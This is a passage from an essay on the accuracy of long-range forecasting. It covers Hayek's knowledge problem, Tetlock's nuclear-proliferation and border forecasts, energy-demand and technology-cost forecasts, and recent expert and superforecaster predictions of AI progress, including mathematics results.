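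The statistician Ville Satopää designed the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator to combine forecasts from people who know different things. The method assumes that forecasters start from a shared prior belief, usually the base rate, and revise it using what each of them knows. It uses the size of those revisions to estimate how information is spread among them, then calculates a combined forecast that can be better informed than any one person's.

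Tetlock and colleagues compared the aggregator with simple averaging on forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes made in 1988 and 1997. When there were enough forecasts to combine, the aggregator was more accurate over 5 and 10 years, but averaging was slightly better over 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge still made a difference at the shorter ranges, but that the 25-year forecasts differed mostly because of noise. If so, forecasters had little separate knowledge to combine at that range.

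The comparison is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. It also favoured the aggregator, because Tetlock and colleagues gave it base rates from the following years, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. People forecasting transformative AI have no comparable base rate, and they disagree about which past events to count.

Pooling forecasts cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. In 1937 no physicist knew of nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, so no way of combining physicists' forecasts would have revealed it. The United States dropped two atomic bombs less than seven years after the discovery.

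Better pooling of facts also doesn't correct a faulty theory. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, distinguishes his "data problem" from a "theory problem". The data problem is that no one can hope to collect all the facts a model needs. The theory problem is that a model of something as complex as an economy may be too incomplete to give a precise prediction even with all the facts.

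### What laboratories and their customers know

Different groups hold the knowledge that AI forecasts depend on. Staff at a leading laboratory know about unpublished methods, failed training runs and test results for unreleased systems. Outsiders have to work from released products, published papers and news of data centres.

Much of this knowledge is secret, which is a different problem from the one Hayek described. A few managers could explain most of it to a forecaster or government inspector in an afternoon if they were willing or the law required it. Disclosure would therefore help outsiders judge current systems, but it would help much less with the systems of five years from now, because the laboratories don't yet know what their research will find. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI must have helped him write AI 2027, but an insider's knowledge goes out of date as methods change.

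Firms that adopt AI know things that the laboratories that develop it don't. Hospital staff, for example, know which records are unreliable, when doctors depart from the written procedure, and who will get the blame if a machine makes a mistake. They could not write all this down for a supplier, because they have never had to list it and may not realize that they know it.

Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice. The Knowledge Problem essay asks how much the reader would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people can't say until they are at an airport with a free fountain nearby, or have just walked five miles on a hot day. Similarly, an office manager who is surveyed about how many clerks an AI system could replace may only be able to guess until she has tried one and found out what else the clerks were doing.

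Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its effects on society face different difficulties. The date when AI will outperform the best programmers depends mainly on a handful of laboratories. Relatively few people hold the relevant facts, but one unexpected result or decision can change the date. The number of accountants with jobs in 2035 depends on thousands of employers, and no forecaster can know what each of them knows. But because the employers decide separately, the total may change more smoothly than employment at any one firm. A forecaster could get the national trend roughly right and still be wrong about most individual firms.

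Kokotajlo and colleagues gathered some dispersed knowledge for AI 2027 through tabletop exercises and invited comments, which probably removed some mistakes from the story. This method is still much looser than pooling probabilities, because the team decided which comments to accept. And if many of the commenters had read the same papers and talked to the same people, their agreement would add little evidence, like that of the three forecasters who read the same newspaper.

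### Whether AI can collect local knowledge

AI may itself weaken Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes much local knowledge explicit and easy to transfer. It can digitise old records and learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts or eye tracking, without anyone having to explain those habits. It can also find patterns that no person could, for example in financial fraud, and process far more of this information at once than a manager can.

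Businesses began to centralise local decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a shopkeeper's advantage in knowing local stock and customers has largely passed to companies such as Walmart, which analyse detailed sales data centrally.

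They set out the argument in a model with a headquarters and two local managers. If local knowledge can't leave the managers' heads, the business produces more when the managers own the equipment that depends on it. Once the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both businesses together, and α is the share of her productivity she would keep without headquarters. If she would keep 20%, for example, central ownership is sure to be best when coordination makes her effort over 60% more productive.

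The model shows what follows if knowledge can be transferred, but it doesn't measure how much can be. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the growth of large firms as evidence. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. That trend began well before modern AI and has other possible causes. It is also evidence about control, which is easier than long-range prediction. A chain that knows what every shop sold this morning can restock by tonight without knowing what people will want in ten years.

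The economist Sinclair Davidson argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI can process information, meaning facts that somebody has already recorded, but can't obtain the knowledge that people gain by acting and choosing in a particular situation. He concludes that central planning remains unworkable, however powerful computers become.

The part of this objection that rests on tacit knowledge is weak, because such knowledge seems much harder to write down than to copy. People can't explain how they balance on a bicycle or recognise a face, but a machine doesn't need their explanation if it can learn from enough examples. Davidson also described AGI as mostly confined to science fiction and relied on a 2019 book for the view that AI can learn only particular skills. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could already cite systems that matched or exceeded people in language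 and vision.

His argument is stronger for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. No system can extract a preference that a person has not formed. It may still predict her choice if many similar people have made similar choices before, just as a café can forecast its cold drink sales on a hot day without knowing what each customer wants. Such prediction works much less well for choices nobody has faced, and a transformative technology would create many of those. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept a similar limit, noting that machine learning can fail in rare situations with little data, though they expect the human advantage in such situations to shrink.

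They also say that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence and innovation, when people have to react quickly to what is happening around them. AI systems, they add, could themselves create many more situations that nobody planned for. A fast transition to advanced AI would be such a time. Forecasters might have far better access to what people know while trying to predict an economy that was changing faster than before.

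## How accurate long-range forecasts have been outside AI

Past forecasts should show how much it matters if nobody holds all the knowledge a long-range forecast needs. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate such forecasts had been for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far it could rely on its own forecasts. He found that people arguing for and against the reliability of long-range forecasting mostly cited a few striking hits or misses. He learned very little from the old forecasts themselves.

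### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use at some time between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. (The level that year was about 370.)

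Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn, and the researchers who tried to check the forecast found figures only for other years.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so he could not check their calibration. He usually could not compare the forecasts with a baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight extension of the trend. Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. Few forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check their work. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but it had so many of the same problems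 that he advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts in science and industry to rate each prediction. By their average ratings, a rough measure, about 45% had come true (Muehlhauser 2017). The most accurate predictions included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The least accurate included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

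Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because they gave chances of up to about 83% to a second list of "less likely" innovations, so those on the main list must have seemed likelier than that. If they gave each innovation on the main list a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

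That is strong evidence that they were overconfident, but not that they knew nothing about the future. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether a 45% success rate is impressive or poor.

### Choosing whose predictions to count

The result also depends on whose predictions researchers score. People tend to remember forecasters who were spectacularly right, so a study of famous forecasters can make forecasting look easier than it is. Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing people who were famous for something other than forecasting in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction.

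Asimov was right on 23 of 52 predictions (44%), Clarke on 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein on 19 of 60 (32%), excluding ambiguous cases and predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. On the predictions that Arb considered difficult, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, but Heinlein was right on only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, but he wrongly expected that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

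Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", though he said he had no clear standard for what would count as good. His choice of writers only partly solves the selection problem. The sample is only three people, and he had glanced at some of their predictions before commissioning the study. Clarke's reputation also rests partly on his early proposal for communications satellites, a subject on which he scored well. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in a typical time span for each author.

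The programmer Dan Luu instead took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their record bad. That list is biased too, because people can become well-known futurists by making bold claims, whether or not the claims come true. Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how generously to grade individual predictions, so another sample of futurists might not resolve their disagreement.

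Comparing forecasts by the same person avoids part of this problem. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false. For 2019, almost three times as many were false or weakly false as were true or weakly true. This fits the common expectation that forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they look, though Kurzweil may have made bolder claims about the later year.

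Karnofsky thinks critics often confuse overconfidence with an inability to foresee anything interesting. In his view, past futurists were often overconfident but still foresaw interesting things. A list of predictions of which half come true could be very useful to a planner if she doesn't treat them as near certainties and if most claims of the same kind turn out false. Nobody has measured how often such claims turn out false.

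### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, avoided most of these faults by asking precise questions and requiring probabilities. But most questions in the tournaments that identified the superforecasters ran for only one to six months. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses.

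Tetlock did, however, have some older forecasts that had not yet been scored. In 1988 he had asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes. After the last forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues compared the specialists' forecasts with those of well-educated people from other fields. They counted 15 forecasters as experts on nuclear proliferation and nine as experts on borders.

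India, Pakistan and North Korea all became declared nuclear powers in this period. Two of them appeared in both years' questions, so there were five positive outcomes out of 42, a 25-year base rate of 12%. Nine of the 40 possible border changes happened, or 23%.

Tetlock and colleagues used two simple baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every case the base rate for the period. The second is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

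| Question | Horizon | Base rate | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
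| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, the experts on proliferation averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average chance of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were also less likely to be wrong (23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts).

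Expertise made no clear difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. The experts' error averaged 0.097 and the non-experts' 0.092, a gap small enough to be chance. Error grew by about 0.005 a year, compared with about 0.002 for proliferation.

The forecasters lost more of their advantage over the base-rate forecast on borders than on proliferation. On borders, their error was about a third lower than that of the base-rate forecast at 10 years, but only a little more than a tenth lower at 25 years. The proliferation experts still had about half the error of the base-rate forecast at 25 years. Some growth in error is inevitable, since more happens in 25 years than in five, but this can't explain the difference between the two subjects, because the error of the base-rate forecast rose by about 0.08 on both between the shortest and longest horizons.

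Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind bomb-making is much better understood than the politics behind border changes. A weapons programme also takes years and leaves traces that specialists follow. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. Many proliferation experts seem to have shared this view, while outsiders did not. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. A small community held much of the relevant knowledge, so that knowledge was less dispersed than in Hayek's examples.

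The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. The samples were small, and the researchers judged expertise by what people said about their own careers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. The proliferation result depends heavily on three countries, so a group that happened to worry about those three in the 1990s would have looked skilled whatever its reasons.

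The researchers checked whether a different history would have changed the result. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the experts would still have been ahead. But on a separate question, the experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no such war, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007. A good record in quiet decades is therefore weak evidence of how well someone judges rare disasters.

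Tetlock and colleagues also extended their error curves past 25 years. They projected that shortly after the 50-year mark, the forecasters' predictions about borders would be no more accurate than always answering 50%. This projection is itself a long-range forecast, and it is based on only three forecast horizons.

### Energy demand in the year 2000

Governments and companies have put far more work into forecasting energy demand, because a power station takes years to build and then runs for decades. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared American energy use in 2000 with experts' forecasts for that year. The country used about 103 exajoules (103 billion billion joules), which was at the very bottom of the range in a government summary of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s.

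The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, nearly twice the actual figure. In 1975 one of its authors lowered it to 172. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a more elaborate model and forecast 168.

All these forecasters extended past economic growth into the future and assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with it, as it had for decades. Then the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 pushed people to use energy more efficiently, and energy use no longer kept pace with the economy. The economy also grew more slowly than expected.

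The models went wrong mainly because they made too little allowance for new technology that would let people do the same things with less energy, rather than because of wrong guesses about prices. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000, and their forecast was still more than 60% too high. Other researchers later found that models of this type gave the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

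The energy forecasts differed widely, yet nearly all of them were too high. An official who used their spread to measure uncertainty would have thought the actual outcome almost impossible. The experts had mostly learned from the same decades of data, so they tended to make the same error.

Some forecasters predicted total energy use accurately for the wrong reasons. In 1963 the research group Resources for the Future got 1980 about right because it expected too little growth before the oil embargo and too much afterwards, and the errors cancelled out. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high. The physicist Amory Lovins came very close to the 2000 figure in a 1976 scenario, which he wrote to show that a low-energy future was possible. But in his scenario energy use was falling by then and nuclear power had disappeared, while in reality use was rising and nuclear plants were still running. An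 accurate total is better evidence of sound reasoning if the forecaster also got the path to it right.

Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast can fail because people act on it. If officials read that demand will exceed supply and respond by insulating homes, the forecast has been useful even though it turns out wrong. Interviews with people in the field suggest that some of the energy studies influenced policy. But this can explain only part of the error, because the embargo was not a response to the forecasts.

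The forecasts also did harm. The US Atomic Energy Commission forecast rapid growth in electricity demand and made optimistic estimates of the price of nuclear power, which helped persuade utilities to subsidise early reactors. Growth in demand then slowed, reactors did not become cheaper as predicted, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering new ones.

More recent energy forecasts have tended to err in the other direction about the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels. According to *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), forecasters have systematically underestimated these technologies. They seem to have put too little trust in trends that continued, so a general warning against extending trends would have misled them, although it would have helped the earlier forecasters, who relied on a trend that broke.

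### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how far people can trust trends in the cost of technologies. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies improve in a similar way, though usually more slowly, with costs falling by a roughly constant percentage each year.

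Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of the cost, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. Then

y in year t = y in year t − 1 + μ + n.

The drift, μ, is the average change per year, which is negative when costs fall. The shock, n, is each year's random departure from that average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is K.

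In this model, the effects of a shock last, so if a new factory makes solar panels unusually cheap this year, next year's price change starts from the lower price. Forecasters who instead fit a straight line through past data assume that costs return to the line after each shock, so they tend to be too confident about the distant future.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that this average will continue. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

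- **New shocks.** Each future year adds a shock with variance K². After τ years, these add up to K²τ.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** The average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies her estimate by τ, which multiplies the variance of its error by τ². This adds K²τ²/m.

Together, these give

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first part grows in proportion to the horizon, and the second grows with its square. With few years of data, the second part soon dominates. The table gives the variance in units of K².

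| Horizon | 5 yearly changes | 20 yearly changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 10 years | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 years | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has been falling by 0.10 a year (roughly 10%), with a K of 0.15. The central forecast for 20 years from now is about 14% of today's cost. If the forecast is based on 20 yearly changes, the cost has about a two-thirds chance of being between 5% and 35% of today's. With only five, the range is 3% to 61%. The true range is wider, because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years.

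Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. They used 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics and milk production. For each possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

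Farmer and Lafond then divided each forecast error by the error size that the model predicted for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, the results should all follow a single known distribution, whether they come from a 2-year forecast for milk or a 15-year forecast for transistors. The results followed it quite closely once the model allowed for the tendency of unusually good years to follow one another. Sudden breaks in trend were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong she is likely to be. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

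Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which nobody would have had at the time. They say that their main results change little when they include or leave out different data, but someone assessing a new technology still has no full record to show whether it will improve.

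Solar panels and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Since then, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Five years of data might not have shown which technology would improve. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest random shocks, so faster trends are usually less certain.

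A second forecasting method doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. Some forecasters use experience curves, which link cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that in most cases their errors were similar in size and in the same direction.

Simple models also work reasonably well for some economic trends. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on about 150 years of data from up to 18 countries. They calculated ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For measures such as growth in income per person, the ranges from one simple model typically contained the outcome 61% to 80% of the time over 10 years, and 53% to 78% over 25 years. Over 50 years, none of the models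 was well calibrated. The forecasts were of averages over the whole period, which are easier to predict than the start of a recession.

A long-range forecast that is honest about its uncertainty can still leave planners with a very wide range. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast how fast people will adopt a technology using S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Their central estimate is that solar power will supply 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a 16-fold difference, even though solar has a long record and they tested their method on past data.

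### From costs to consequences

Farmer and Lafond studied only costs because they had the data and could compare costs across technologies. Even then, it was difficult to find a unit that stayed the same over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same now as in 1960, but televisions have improved, and a record of their prices misses most of that improvement.

Social consequences can seldom be measured in a constant unit. For example, there is no yearly measure of how far a technology has changed family life or the balance of power between states. A new technology also has no record of effects from which to estimate a drift or the usual size of the shocks, so m in the formula is zero. Even when a record exists, people can change course in response to what they see. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that S-curves describe regularities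 in past data and are not laws, and that careless users can make a political struggle look like an inevitable process.

Tests like Farmer and Lafond's give some support to the trend lines behind the early part of AI 2027, but the scenario's account of how a company and two governments behave in a crisis is closer to a forecast about borders, where experts had no advantage.

California's electricity crisis shows that forecasters can predict a trend accurately and still miss a crisis. From 1988 the state's energy commission generally forecast peak demand to within 5%. Yet in 2000 and 2001 the state suffered repeated power cuts. A dry winter reduced hydroelectric power from the north-west, neighbouring states had less electricity to spare, and many power plants shut down at the same time. Newly deregulated utilities had to buy on a volatile market, where some suppliers could manipulate prices,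 while customers on fixed rates had no reason to use less. Many people blamed the commission for failing to foresee the growth in demand, although it had tended to overestimate demand.

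## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Forecasters began making large numbers of checkable forecasts about AI only in the past decade, so AI has no 25-year record like the one for nuclear weapons. Some of the best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. The organisers asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts a total of 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and encouraged them to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

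### Faster AI and slower climate technology

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
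| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% had a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% had a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four questions. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but only if the four results are treated as independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

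The same participants were too optimistic about two climate technologies, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

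The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, so making all their forecasts more optimistic would not have corrected them. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate when progress was fast but less so when it was slow. Their greater accuracy on AI is therefore weak evidence that experts usually judge the pace of their own field better.

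### Experts, crowds and trend lines

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, with a typical score that would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. Knowledge and practice clearly helped, but neither superforecaster status nor expertise in the field was a reason to prefer one participant's forecast to another's.

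Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Over about three years, then, a trend line is a strong alternative to expert judgement, and a forecaster who departs from it should have a specific reason. The result does not support relying on trend lines over 20 years, because a trend has far more time to break, as the one in American energy use did after 1973.

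The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no more accurate than the trend line. Combining forecasts also could not correct an error that most of the group shared. Most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so the median was too low as well.

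The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People who thought extinction likely were about as accurate on the short-range questions as people who thought it very unlikely, so neither group can cite the tournament as support for its estimate of the risk. The test may have missed a modest link, because it had only 38 questions and the participants' scores were close together.

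### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks largely the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons, so readers can see why the experts disagree.

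Experts disagree a great deal about the future of AI. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. The median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, but reporting only that figure omits both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

LEAP's forecasts of AI test scores have repeatedly been too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of hard programming problems, according to the Forecasting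 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the model had solved 5 of the 15 problems, so one or two lucky answers would change the score a lot.

The panel had a similar experience in spring 2026 when forecasting time horizons. The evaluator METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes at a set success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the median expert forecast that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

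Experts in the same survey also forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median date as 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or about 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

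LEAP also asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach one of the top two levels, which start at about the importance of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution and so correspond roughly to transformative AI. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

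### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had since solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

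The more confident forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were within about 18 months of solving one of the problems. The doubters pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, and many of them thought the rest needed new concepts that current AI could not produce.

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hassabis was about two months too early and wrong about which company would do it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*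 (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be announced so soon. The central estimate for a proof on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). In the thirteenth and latest wave of LEAP, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, Williams reports. With five problems left, that is about 2% for each if they are equally likely. AI did no better, as Claude gave a 0.05% chance when asked how likely a proof was within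 a 40-day window.

Some of these numbers make the forecasters look worse than they were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. A single miss on a 10% forecast is also weak evidence against the superforecasters.

LEAP's question also counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule led him to put the chance by 2027 at only 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Because both solutions came in 2026, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". The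 panel's 10% forecast will then earn a good Brier score, even though AI solved two of the problems a year before the deadline.

The question's detailed terms can't explain the forecast for 2040, because a two-year wait would hardly matter by then. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not even substantially help with any of the problems in the next 15 years. The Riemann proof wasn't an isolated piece of luck either, because OpenAI had released 706 significant mathematical results on a single day in October. The forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI was improving at mathematics in general.

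The next famous problem to move markets was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Within about a week, the price on a market for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction, but also that the old price was too low. If a 5% forecast is well calibrated, there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 50%. One such jump could be bad luck, but frequent jumps would show that the earlier prices had been too low.

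### Surveys that move by decades

Other researchers have surveyed much larger numbers of AI scientists, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the median forecasts have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

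ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was a big enough surprise to justify changing a forecast. The 2023 survey also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people. Either way, a median that can move by more than a decade in a year is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the exact date.

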